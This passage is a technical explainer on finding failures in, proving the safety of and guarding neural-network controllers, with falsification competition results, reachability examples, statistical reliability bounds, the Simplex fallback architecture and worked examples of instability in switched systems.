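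The tool did much worse on neural controllers. One of the competition's systems uses a neural network to hold a magnet in the air at a requested height. After each change of height, the error must soon settle within a small tolerance, set mainly as a percentage of the height. The table shows successful attempts out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets. FReaK is the model-building tool from the 2025 competition.

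| Neural-controller requirement | Random | LLM-Falsifier | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, 3% tolerance | 10 (39) | 1 (97) | 10 (2) |
| Magnet, 4% tolerance | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) |
| Magnet, three-part requirement | 0 | 10 (1) | 10 (192) |
| Steam condenser | 0 | 0 | 10 (45) |

Knowing that an input is called "reference" doesn't help much to predict which sequence of heights will make a neural network fail. On the 3% requirement, the language model did worse than random sampling. The three-part requirement is an exception, but the names can't explain it, because GPT-5-nano also succeeded immediately with the prompt that left them out. The language model may propose simpler inputs than a random sampler does, such as a constant height.

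In the magnet tests, a small change in the requirement also made violations much harder to find. Random sampling found a violation every time at a tolerance of 3%, but at 4% it found none in ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each, even though violations still existed.

Language models are also slow. With GPT-5-mini, each step on the transmission took about 82 seconds, so the method makes most sense when a single simulation takes a long time.

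### The 2026 competition

Eight tools took part in the falsification category of ARCH-COMP 2026, with the same limits on attempts and simulations as the year before. Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner because the tools work very differently and not all of them attempted every requirement. The results compare tools and provide little evidence of how safe typical controllers are. Menghi and colleagues explain that the organisers set some of the limits in the requirements so that violations would exist but be hard to find.

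Both new tools use AI for the search. CRLFal trains a DDPG network to break the system, rewarding behaviour that contributes to a violation. It broke the transmission's speed limit in all ten attempts, after 31 simulations on average, while random sampling never did. GLLMPro prompts GPT-5 for up to eight inputs at a time and discards any that are invalid or repeated.

GLLMPro had more success with the magnet than LLM-Falsifier. In the competition format that fixes the number of constant steps in each input, GLLMPro found a violation of the 4% requirement in all ten attempts, after 170 simulations on average. ForeSee, a tool designed for the scale problem, succeeded in five attempts, random sampling in four and PSY-TaLiRo in none. PSY-TaLiRo's result is from 2025, and it had to split 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for the magnet. GLLMPro had a larger language model and fifteen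 times LLM-Falsifier's budget, so its success doesn't show that its design is better. Both tools used OpenAI models from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

No tool broke the steam condenser's neural controller in 2026. FReaK, which had broken it in every attempt the year before, did not enter.

The format of the input can matter more than the search method. On one of the gear requirements, random sampling succeeded in only one of ten attempts in the free format, after 923 simulations, but in every attempt in the fixed format, after about 20. This is probably because sudden steps in the throttle and brake make the car change gear more often. Song and colleagues used one way of constructing inputs for each system and tool, so a different one might have exposed failures in the twelve controllers where they found none, even with the same solvers.

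Part-X, a method in the competition and an option in PSY-TaLiRo, is meant to provide useful information even when a search finds no violation. It estimates what share of the permitted inputs would cause one. For the condenser in the free format, it found no violation and estimated the share as zero, with a 95% confidence interval that was also zero to the printed precision. However, the violations FReaK found in 2025 show that failing inputs exist. On a requirement for a line of five cars, Part-X gave the same estimate even though it had found violations in nine of its ten attempts. A good search may therefore find failing inputs even when they are so rare that their share rounds to zero.

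### Have newer tools broken controllers that older ones could not?

Search methods built for AI controllers have, in several cases, found failures that standard tools missed. Synthify found failures in three controllers where PSY-TaLiRo found none. Mosaic found failures in the DDPG cruise controller and one of the supervised cruise controllers, while Breach had failed on both in all 30 attempts at the safe-distance requirement. FReaK found failures in the condenser's controller and in the magnet's controller at 4%, where random sampling and most of the other tools with results found none. It is therefore only weak evidence that a neural controller is safe when one or two standard solvers find no failures.

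The condenser is stronger evidence of the older tools' limits than the supervised cruise controller, because several kinds of search failed on it. Random sampling made the cruise controller fail in 5 of 30 attempts, so its failures were not rare, and Breach might have found them with a different solver.

Systems without neural networks also have hard-to-find failures, such as violations of the transmission's speed limit and crashes of a simulated F-16. Random sampling never made the F-16 hit the ground, although its conventional collision-avoidance software can fail. In the 2025 competition, FReaK found a speed-limit violation after about five simulations on average and an F-16 crash after one. None of the studies compared a neural and a traditional controller on the same plant with both an old and a new tool, so they can't show that failures are harder to find in neural controllers.

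The studies also leave the twelve clean controllers unresolved, because none set out to retest them under the original requirements. Running FReaK on the twelve would take little work, since the models and trained networks are public and FReaK needed fewer than 200 simulations on average for each neural controller it found a violation in during the competition.

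## What proofs and counts of clean runs can establish

Searches found no failures in twelve of the benchmark's AI controllers, but finding no failures doesn't measure how safe a controller is. Two other methods can support a claim of safety. Reachability analysis can prove that, in a mathematical model of the system, no permitted starting state leads to a violation. Statistics can put an upper limit on the probability of failure when many random runs are clean. So far, the proofs work only for small models over short periods, and showing that a failure rate is very low takes an impractical number of runs.

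### Enclosing every possible state

Reachability analysis follows a set of starting states through the controller and the plant, whereas a simulation follows only one. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that computing the exact set of reachable states is intractable for nonlinear plants with neural controllers. Tools instead compute, at each time step, a larger set that contains every state the system can reach. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for the whole period analyzed. An overlap is inconclusive, because the system may never reach the states in it.

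Suppose a tank's water level is $x$ centimetres above its target. The controller has one neuron, and at each step the pump lowers the level by the neuron's output, $u$:

$$u_k = \max(0,\; 0.5\,x_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k - u_k$$

The level starts between 2 and 4 cm too high, so the neuron's output is between 1 and 2. The simplest method treats these two ranges separately. The lowest possible new level is 2 − 2 = 0, and the highest is 4 − 1 = 3. In reality, each step halves the excess, so the new level is between 1 and 2 cm. Repeating the calculation makes the error grow:

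| Step | True range (cm) | Computed range (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | −1.5 to 3 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −3 to 3 |
| 4 | 0.125 to 0.25 | −4.5 to 3 |

If the level must never fall more than 2 cm below its target, this method fails at step 3 to prove that the requirement is met, even though the level never falls below the target.

The error arises because the calculation combines the fullest tank with the command that the controller gives only for the emptiest one. Better tools track how the command depends on the state. Here, $u$ equals $0.5x$ whenever $x$ is positive, so substituting $0.5x$ for $u$ gives the exact range. If the range of $x$ includes zero, the neuron's response bends at zero, and many tools enclose the response between two straight lines. The gap between the lines introduces new error, and a large network can add hundreds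 of such gaps at each step.

The wrapping effect is a further problem in systems with several variables. If a tool stores the possible states as an upright square and the plant turns that square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains the result is 41% wider than the original. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), directly chaining an analysis of the network to one of the plant often made errors compound rapidly because of this effect.

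One remedy is to analyse several steps as a single problem. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this symbolic analysis and the step-by-step method concrete. *Closing the Loop* (2026) treats the concrete method as a loose default and the symbolic one as a tighter refinement. In the tank example, combining three steps gives the exact result $x_3 = x_0/8$, but for a real network the combined problem gets harder with every added step.

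Another remedy is to split the starting set and analyze each piece separately. If the pieces are 2 to 3 cm and 3 to 4 cm, the simple method gives a combined range of 0.5 to 2.5 cm after one step, which is 2 cm wide instead of 3. However, the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables in the system.

### The 2026 competition for neural controllers

The yearly ARCH competition has a category for proofs about neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on twelve systems. The largest systems have 12 state variables, and no network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The table shows seven of the systems.

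| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Period | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 5 s | All four tools, in 0.1 to 3 s |
| Unicycle robot | 4 | 500 | 10 s | Three tools, in 7 to 11 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 3 s | Three tools, in 3 to 7 s |
| Navigating robot, standard training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | Two tools, in 135 and 412 s |
| Navigating robot, robust training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | All four tools, in 2 to 33 s |
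| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 5 s | CORA in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 s | None |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Not given | 10 s | CORA, for a smaller starting set only |

Tools proved at least one requirement for each of four of the other five systems: an oscillating cart, two pendulums and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For the collision-avoidance system, they assumed a fixed rule for the pilot's acceleration instead of covering every permitted choice. Three tools found a violation in the fifth system, a model airplane.

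In Sasaki and colleagues' paper, a tool returns "unknown" when its sets are too large to settle the question. The paper lists no time-outs. In the docking problem, CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its computed set grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the requirement, a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach completed a proof after halving the range of starting speeds.

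The pole on a cart is hard to verify because its controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run takes 500 steps and the over-estimate can grow at each one. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the starting range of each variable to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set.

The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. The robust version of the navigating robot's controller was trained on sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for the standard version.

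A proof about a controller depends on the model used. For the single pendulum, three tools proved that the controller brings the pendulum into the required range in time, while immrax found a violation. Both results can be correct because the models differ. In the three tools' models, the controller holds each command for 0.05 seconds, as the competition specifies, whereas in immrax's model it updates its command continuously.

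### How these systems compare with industrial models

The competition and the nine-system benchmark both include cruise control and use the same formula for the safe distance. In the competition, the cars start 79 to 100 metres apart, when the safe distance is about 52 metres. The lead car then brakes in one prescribed way, and the proof covers the next five seconds, or 50 control steps. A proof of the benchmark's requirement would have to cover every pattern of acceleration the lead car is permitted to follow over 50 seconds, or 500 steps.

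The longer period and the freely varying input are likely to cause more trouble than the size of the network. The benchmark's cruise controller has 512 hidden neurons, about as many as the unicycle's.

The plant models also differ greatly. A few equations describe each plant in the competition, while Song and colleagues' models have between 56 and 919 Simulink blocks. Block counts can't be compared directly with numbers of state variables, but a reachability tool needs a mathematical description of every block that affects the result. Yusuf and Gaaloul found that AI-enabled Simulink controllers rely heavily on discrete elements, such as delays and memory, and on blocks that contain the engineer's own code. These would need to be translated into a form the tool can use, which could introduce errors. The steam condenser, with only 56 blocks, might be the most practical place to start. Many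 engineers avoid the problem by verifying only a simpler fallback controller.

### What a clean record shows

Statistics needs no equations for the plant. Suppose that each random run has the same probability $p$ of a violation, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

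$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided that $n$ is above 30.

For the 100 random runs in the nine-system benchmark, the bound is 3%. A cruise controller that failed to keep its safe distance in 3% of 50-second runs would do so about once every 28 minutes, if real traffic resembled the random inputs. Such a controller would have about a 5% chance of passing all 100 runs. If all 23 AI controllers in the benchmark failed this often, on average about one would pass. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence if a researcher chose the controller because of it.

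The same reasoning applies to operating hours. Showing that a controller's failure rate is below $\lambda$ per hour takes about $3/\lambda$ hours without a failure. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, that is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA studied an even stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails once in ten billion hours on average, so waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

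Faster tests could shorten this time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system handling one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. They reject this approach for real-time control, where inputs arrive many times a second and a test usually takes at least as long as normal operation.

Modern simulation weakens that objection for some plants. In Song and colleagues' experiments, simulating 35 seconds of the steam condenser took about 0.3 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 computers could simulate three billion hours in less than four months. But the resulting bound would apply only to the simulated condenser, and nobody could show that the simulation is accurate enough to reproduce failures that rare. Some models, such as the rocket with its MPC controller, also run too slowly for this.

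Engineers can also extrapolate a program's reliability from the effect of earlier bug fixes. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examine, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even riskier for a neural network, because retraining can introduce new failures while removing old ones.

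The reliability of a redundant system depends on whether its parts fail independently. Suppose three programs vote on each command, and each gives a wrong answer once in a million inputs. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli add that testing can't confirm independence at such low rates, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. An AI controller and a traditional controller could also fail together, for instance if both depend on the same faulty sensor.

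Counts of clean runs can show that a system meets a less demanding target. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) use the example of New York's taxis, which have one critical crash per 134 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle matches that record takes about 400 million miles without a critical crash, which the whole fleet of 13,437 taxis would drive in about five months. Any significant change to the software would restart the count.

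### Why a falsification rate is not a failure probability

An explanation by Stanford AI Lab distinguishes finding any input that causes a failure from estimating how likely failure is, which requires a model of how often each input occurs. Suppose a car fails to keep a safe distance only when the lead car brakes in a pattern that occurs once in a million trips. A solver that finds this pattern in all 30 attempts has a falsification rate of 100%, but the probability of failure is one in a million per trip. A solver could also miss a fairly common failure every time if the robustness value directed its search toward other inputs.

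The 3/n rule therefore doesn't apply to inputs chosen by a search. Each of the twelve AI controllers for which the search found no failure went through about 36,000 simulations, and the rule would put its failure probability below one in 12,000. But the solver chose many of the inputs using earlier results, so the runs were not independent, and the inputs didn't follow the frequencies of real use. A search that finds no failures may be better evidence than the same number of random runs, because it concentrates on inputs that look dangerous, but it doesn't give a bound on the failure probability. Random runs do give a bound, but it applies only to inputs generated in the same way.

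Testers can correct for a deliberate focus on dangerous inputs if they know how often those inputs occur. This method, importance sampling, weights each failure by the input's probability in use, $p(x)$, divided by its probability in the test, $q(x)$:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{failed runs}} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose hard braking occurs in one trip in 10,000, but a tester includes it in half of 1,000 runs. If 100 of the hard-braking runs fail and all the others are clean, each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated failure probability is then 0.00002, or two in 100,000 trips. But the 500 clean runs without hard braking only show that ordinary trips fail less than 0.6% of the time, a limit 300 times the estimate. The result is reliable only if the tester has found all the important kinds of failure.

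That is difficult to guarantee. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure instead of exploring others. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a procedure for searching for the whole region where failures are likely, then concentrating tests there and calculating a bound on the failure probability.

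### Wrong models, faulty sensors and wrong requirements

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that a proof about a neural network is useful in practice only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions about its environment. Clean simulated runs are also useful only when engineers make these connections.

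A proof assumes, among other things, that its model matches the machine. The learned quadrotor controller that flew well in a simple simulation failed once the simulation included realistic motors. A proof based on the simple model would still have been mathematically correct, but it would not have predicted this failure. Tests on the real machine don't rely on this assumption, but engineers can run far fewer of them than in simulation.

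An engineer can account for small sensor errors by enlarging the set of states in a proof or adding random noise to simulated runs. Neither method covers a blocked radar or a frozen reading unless someone includes that fault.

The assumed inputs may also leave out dangerous events. At 30 m/s, the cruise-control car needs 150 metres to stop at its maximum braking of 3 m/s², but its safe distance is only 52 metres. If the lead car hit an obstacle and stopped instantly, a car following at that distance would crash into it. A proof that assumes the lead car brakes more gently doesn't cover this case.

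Finally, the requirement may be incomplete. Both a proof and a million clean runs could confirm that the overcautious car crawling at 2 m/s keeps its safe distance, but the requirement does not cover the risk that traffic behind could run into it.

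## What theory says about switching between controllers

Engineers can rarely prove that a neural controller of industrial size is safe, but they can build a system that stays safe when its neural controller makes a mistake. They usually add a simpler controller that takes over when the system gets close to an unsafe state. Theory gives exact conditions under which this works, some of which are hard to meet. It also shows that switching can make a system unstable even when each controller alone would keep it stable.

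### The Simplex architecture

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Lui Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that diverse software is automatically robust, and proposed relying on a simple component to rescue a complex one. In this design, called the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller, today often a neural network, normally runs the plant. A simpler and better understood controller serves as a fallback, and a monitor decides which one runs the plant. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of the other.

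The argument that such a system is safe has five premises:

1. The fallback controller can keep the plant safe from every state in a known set, the recoverable region.
2. The plant starts in that region.
3. The monitor has an accurate measurement of the plant's state.
4. The monitor switches to the fallback before the AI controller can take the plant out of the region.
5. The handover works.

If all five hold, the plant is always in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. The argument assumes nothing about the AI controller except the limits on its commands, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof, which is a large part of the design's appeal. In their 2026 research agenda, Zheng and colleagues use a Simplex architecture as the last line of defence for machines that include large language models.

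A monitor that never let the AI controller act would also satisfy the argument, so the design is useful only if the recoverable region is large. Engineers often compute the region with a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that the fallback controller always reduces. A plant that starts below a given energy level stays below it, so the region consists of all states below the highest level that contains no unsafe state. In the original design, this region is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) reports that this region is usually very conservative, so the monitor restricts the AI controller more than it needs to.

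One way to enlarge the region is to give the fallback a less demanding task. Zhong and colleagues point out that both controllers in the original design perform the same task, whereas the fallback in many later designs only keeps the plant out of danger. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, give the monitor several fallback controllers to choose from, because one may recover from states that another can't.

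### When the monitor must switch

A monitor checks the plant at intervals, and a switch takes time to have an effect. Let $\delta$ be the longest time for which the AI controller could still influence the plant if the monitor leaves it in charge now and switches at the next check. The AI controller may stay in charge only if

$$\text{Reach}(x,\delta) \subseteq R$$

where $R$ is the recoverable region and $\text{Reach}(x,\delta)$ contains every state that the plant can reach from its present state $x$ within that time, whatever the AI controller commands.

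The cruise-control car's safe distance grows by 1.4 metres for every extra 1 m/s of speed. The car's margin is its actual gap to the lead car minus that safe distance. Suppose the lead car holds a constant speed, the following car is closing in at $w$ m/s, and the fallback controller brakes at the permitted maximum of 3 m/s². Braking shortens the safe distance by 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 metres every second. If $w$ is below 4.2, the margin starts to grow as soon as the car brakes. Otherwise, the margin shrinks by $(w-4.2)^2/6$ metres before the closing speed drops to 4.2 m/s and the margin starts to recover. At an initial closing speed of 10 m/s, the margin shrinks by 5.6 metres.

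The worst thing the AI controller can do during the delay is to accelerate at its maximum of 2 m/s². This raises the closing speed by $2\delta$ and lengthens the safe distance by 2.8 metres per second. The AI controller may therefore stay in charge while

$$m \;\ge\; (w+2.8)\,\delta + \delta^2 + \frac{\max(0,\; w+2\delta-4.2)^2}{6}$$

At 10 m/s, the required margin rises from 5.6 metres without delay to 7.3 metres with a delay of 0.1 seconds and 14.4 metres with a delay of 0.5 seconds. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) warn that designers have to determine this delay precisely. If designers overlook a delay, the system can become unstable, and a long delay keeps the AI controller out of use.

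A simple inequality like this one takes almost no time to check. Some monitors instead recompute the reachable states in every control period, which gives the AI controller more freedom. Jäger and colleagues object that this calculation may not finish in time on a small onboard computer.

### What happens when a premise fails

The recoverable region is only as accurate as the model used to compute it. If ice cuts the car's braking to 1 m/s², the car needs a margin of 37 metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s, even without any delay. A monitor designed for normal braking would follow its rule and still switch too late for the fallback to keep the safe distance.

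The assumption about the lead car matters as much. With half a second's delay, the fallback may take over with 7.7 metres of margin left and a closing speed of 11 m/s. If the lead car starts braking at 3 m/s² at that moment, the closing speed no longer falls, and the margin is gone in 1.1 seconds. A region that allows for a braking lead car has to be smaller, so the AI controller would be in charge less often.

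The plant can also leave the region without any error by the AI controller. For example, the safe distance at 20 m/s is 38 metres, so if another car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the gap violates the requirement before either controller can respond.

A sensor error can make both the monitor and the fallback fail. If the radar overstates the gap by 10 metres, the monitor switches to the fallback when the true margin is 4.4 metres instead of 14.4. The fallback probably uses the same radar, so it may also brake too gently.

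Finally, the handover can fail. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in 2005. Its fuel system gave control to whichever of two computers appeared healthier, but the chosen computer couldn't send commands to the fuel pumps, and the tanks feeding those engines ran empty. The crew got no early warning because the warning computer was designed to ignore a separate low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Neural networks add another risk because they typically run on a large operating system that can crash or deliver commands late. Nesti and colleagues therefore run the monitor and the fallback in a separate, protected part of the same chip, where a fault in the network's software can't block them.

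### Safe-visor and noisy plants

The Simplex argument depends on a limit to how far disturbances can push the plant, but many noise models have no such limit. In Zhong and colleagues' two-car example, the lead car's speed changes at every step by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution. Changes of more than five standard deviations occur only about once in 1.7 million steps, but they can occur, so no state is recoverable with certainty.

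Safe-visor, a version of the architecture, gives a probability of meeting the safety requirement instead. Its fallback, the safety advisor, chooses the command that maximises this probability. A supervisor checks each command from the AI controller against a rule derived from the same requirement, and substitutes the advisor's command if the AI controller's command breaks the rule. The supervisor also takes account of the run so far, because small risks accumulate. If it accepted a 1% risk at each of 100 steps, the total risk would be about 63%.

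Safe-visor can also enforce requirements about the order of events, which a fixed set of safe states can't express. The guarantee holds for any AI controller, however engineers trained it, because the supervisor doesn't depend on the reward function.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. To find the probabilities, Zhong and colleagues divide the plant's states into a finite number of cells and account for the error this causes. With 100 divisions per variable, three variables give a million cells and six give a trillion. They reduce the computation by designing the advisor on a simplified model with fewer variables. The probabilities still depend on the assumed noise, and the speed of a real lead car isn't drawn at random from a normal distribution.

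### How two stable systems can become unstable

Some hybrid controllers switch to improve performance, using whichever controller suits the current state. The Simplex argument doesn't cover these hybrid controllers, and a bad switching rule can cause harm that neither controller would cause alone.

Suppose $x$ and $y$ measure how far two quantities are from their targets. The plant follows system A under one controller and system B under the other:

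$$\text{A:}\quad x'=-0.1x+y,\quad y'=-10x-0.1y$$

$$\text{B:}\quad x'=-0.1x+10y,\quad y'=-x-0.1y$$

Each system alone is stable. The state circles the target clockwise, takes about one second per half turn, and ends each half turn about 10% closer. But the path is elliptical. From the point (1, 0), system A carries the state to (0, −3.0), three times as far from the target, and then to (−0.9, 0). System B stretches the path in the other direction.

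Now use A where $xy$ is negative and B where $xy$ is positive:

| Time (s) | State $(x, y)$ | System that takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | A |
| 0.50 | (0, −3.0) | B |
| 0.99 | (−9.1, 0) | A |
| 1.49 | (0, 27.2) | B |
| 1.99 | (82.0, 0) | A |

The distance from the target grows about ninefold every half turn. The squared distance shows why:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2) = -0.2\,(x^2+y^2) \mp 18\,xy$$

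The minus sign applies to A and the plus sign to B. This rule always picks the system for which the last term is positive, so it uses only the part of each ellipse that leads away from the target. The paper *Nonstandard Hopf bifurcation* (2010) analyses switched systems built from equations of this form.

The opposite rule makes the last term negative. The state's distance then shrinks to 9% of its previous value every half turn, much faster than under either system alone. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, note that careful switching can stabilise a plant even when each of its controllers alone would leave it unstable.

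An engineer would choose the good rule, but a measurement delay can turn it into the bad one. The sign of $xy$ changes every quarter turn, which takes half a second in this example. If the measurements are half a second old, the good rule therefore selects the wrong system each time.

### Slow, fast and intermediate switching

The effect also depends on how often the controllers alternate. The next table shows the long-run result when A and B alternate on a fixed schedule, regardless of the system's state.

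| Time between switches | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Falls by 10% per second |
| 0.5 s | Grows ninefold per second |
| 1 s | Falls by 10% per second |
| 1.5 s | Nearly doubles every second |
| 12 s | Falls by 10% per second |

Switching once a second is harmless because each system completes almost exactly half a turn between switches. A test at that rate would not reveal the harm caused by switching every 0.5 or 1.5 seconds.

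Very fast switching has roughly the same effect as averaging the two systems, because neither can move the state far in a tenth of a second. The mean of A and B is $x'=-0.1x+5.5y$, $y'=-5.5x-0.1y$. Under this system, the state circles the target while getting steadily closer to it.

Lawley, Mattingly and Reed (2013), in *Sensitivity to Switching Rates in Stochastically Switched ODEs*, prove general results for linear systems that switch at random times. Switching is stable if it is slow enough and each system is stable, or if it is fast enough and the average of the systems is stable. At intermediate rates, the state can grow without limit even when each system and the average are stable. They also construct examples in which the switched system alternates between stable and unstable any number of times as the switching rate rises.

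The average of two stable systems can be unstable. For example, the system $x'=-x+10y$, $y'=-y$ and the system $x'=-x$, $y'=10x-y$ are both stable. Their average is $x'=-x+5y$, $y'=5x-y$. If $x$ and $y$ start equal and nonzero in the averaged system, both grow exponentially at a rate of 4 per second, which is more than fiftyfold in one second.

If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, a monitor that switches rapidly between them sends the vehicle straight at the obstacle. Blending the two commands also cancels them out, and Jäger and colleagues list this cancellation among the reasons blended controllers are hard to certify.

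### Keeping a switched system stable

The strongest remedy is a common Lyapunov function, a single energy-like function that decreases whichever controller is active. If one exists, no switching pattern can make the system unstable, so A and B can't have one. Lin and Antsaklis add that, for linear systems, one exists if the system is stable under every switching pattern.

In practice, engineers look for a quadratic function such as $ax^2+bxy+cy^2$, because standard software can search for these quickly. A failed search does not prove that switching can cause instability, since Lin and Antsaklis give two systems that have no common quadratic function but are stable under any switching.

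Testing many switching patterns can't replace a proof either. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) constructs a system whose most unstable switching patterns never repeat exactly, so checking only repeating patterns can miss the instability. According to Shorten, Wirth and colleagues in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, deciding whether a switched system is stable is computationally intractable in general.

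Another remedy is a minimum dwell time, during which the monitor may not switch again. Systems A and B can each multiply the distance by at most $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, before their decay of 10% per second makes up for it. Lawley and colleagues' proof for slow switching compares these two effects. The state is sure to shrink between switches if the dwell time $\tau$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{10}\;e^{-0.1\tau} < 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau > \frac{\ln\sqrt{10}}{0.1} \approx 11.5 \text{ seconds}$$

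Switching between this pair every 11.42 seconds still makes the state grow slowly, so the limit is almost exact. Occasional faster switches don't destabilize the system if the average time between switches is long enough.

A dwell time conflicts with safety if it applies in both directions, because a monitor can't wait 11.5 seconds before switching to the fallback. The designer can instead apply it only to the return to the AI controller. In the example, a full cycle of two switches multiplies the distance by at most 10 before decay, so the fallback would have to keep control for just over 23 seconds each time. Even then, the distance could triple shortly after a switch, which might break a hard safety requirement even though the system eventually settles.

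Hysteresis uses two thresholds instead of a timer. The cruise-control monitor might switch to the fallback when the margin falls to 15 metres and return control only when it exceeds 20. If the margin can't grow by more than 5 metres per second, the fallback keeps control for at least a second. Peet gives the thermostat as the typical example in lecture notes on switched systems. Hysteresis prevents rapid switching around one threshold, but it doesn't guarantee stability. If the system switched between A and B only after $xy$ had passed zero by a fixed amount, a large state would cross that band almost immediately and keep growing.

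*Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) gives a stability condition that allows a separate energy function for each controller. The system is stable if, each time a controller takes over, its energy is lower than when it last gave up control. The runaway example breaks this condition because the energy of system A, $10x^2+y^2$, is about 9 when A first hands over and 820 when it takes over again.

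Most of these remedies require an energy function or a known decay rate for both controllers, and a neural network seldom has either. The Simplex argument requires an energy function only for the fallback. Suppose A is the fallback, its energy function is $10x^2+y^2$, and the recoverable region is $10x^2+y^2\le 100$. The monitor switches from B to A before the energy exceeds 100, and A can only reduce it, so the state stays in the region however often the controllers alternate. It may still circle near the edge without settling, so a Simplex system can be safe but perform badly.

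### The failure rate of a hybrid controller

Real monitors and fallbacks sometimes fail, so an engineer needs to know how often the whole system does. Suppose the AI controller gets the plant into danger $\lambda$ times per hour, and each case would become a violation if nobody intervened. The monitor misses a danger, or responds too late, with probability $p_{\text{miss}}$. After a timely switch, the fallback fails to recover with probability $p_{\text{fail}}$. The monitor also switches needlessly $\nu$ times per hour, and each needless switch causes a violation with probability $p_{\text{harm}}$. The hybrid's failure rate is then

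$$F = \lambda\,\bigl[\,p_{\text{miss}} + (1-p_{\text{miss}})\,p_{\text{fail}}\,\bigr] + \nu\,p_{\text{harm}}$$

The table uses invented numbers, with one danger per 1,000 hours in every case.

| Case | Missed dangers | Failed recoveries | Needless switches per hour | Harm per needless switch | Hours per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI controller alone | – | – | – | – | 1,000 |
| Basic hybrid | 1% | 2% | 0.1 | 0.01% | 25,100 |
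| More cautious monitor | 0.1% | 2% | 1 | 0.01% | 8,300 |
| Riskier switches | 1% | 2% | 0.1 | 1% | 970 |
| Weak fallback in real danger | 1% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.01% | 1,900 |

The basic hybrid is 25 times as reliable as the AI controller alone. The University of Illinois course slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity* use $R(t)=e^{-Ft}$ to convert a failure rate $F$ into the chance of completing a mission of $t$ hours without failure. Over 1,000 hours, that chance is 37% for the AI controller and 96% for the hybrid.

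Making the monitor more cautious cuts missed dangers by 90% but makes the system three times less reliable, because needless switches then cause most of the violations. If each needless switch is riskier, the hybrid does slightly worse than the AI controller alone. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 case in which a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data. The rates were real because the aircraft was stalling, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays during the recovery.

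Designers must also compare the hybrid with the fallback alone. If the fallback would fail once in 100,000 hours, the basic hybrid fails four times as often, and the only reason to build it is better performance. A hybrid can be safer than both of its controllers if each handles situations that the other can't and the monitor picks the right one. But the Simplex argument establishes, at most, that the hybrid is as safe as the fallback while the AI controller runs the system most of the time.

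### Why the two failure probabilities can't simply be multiplied

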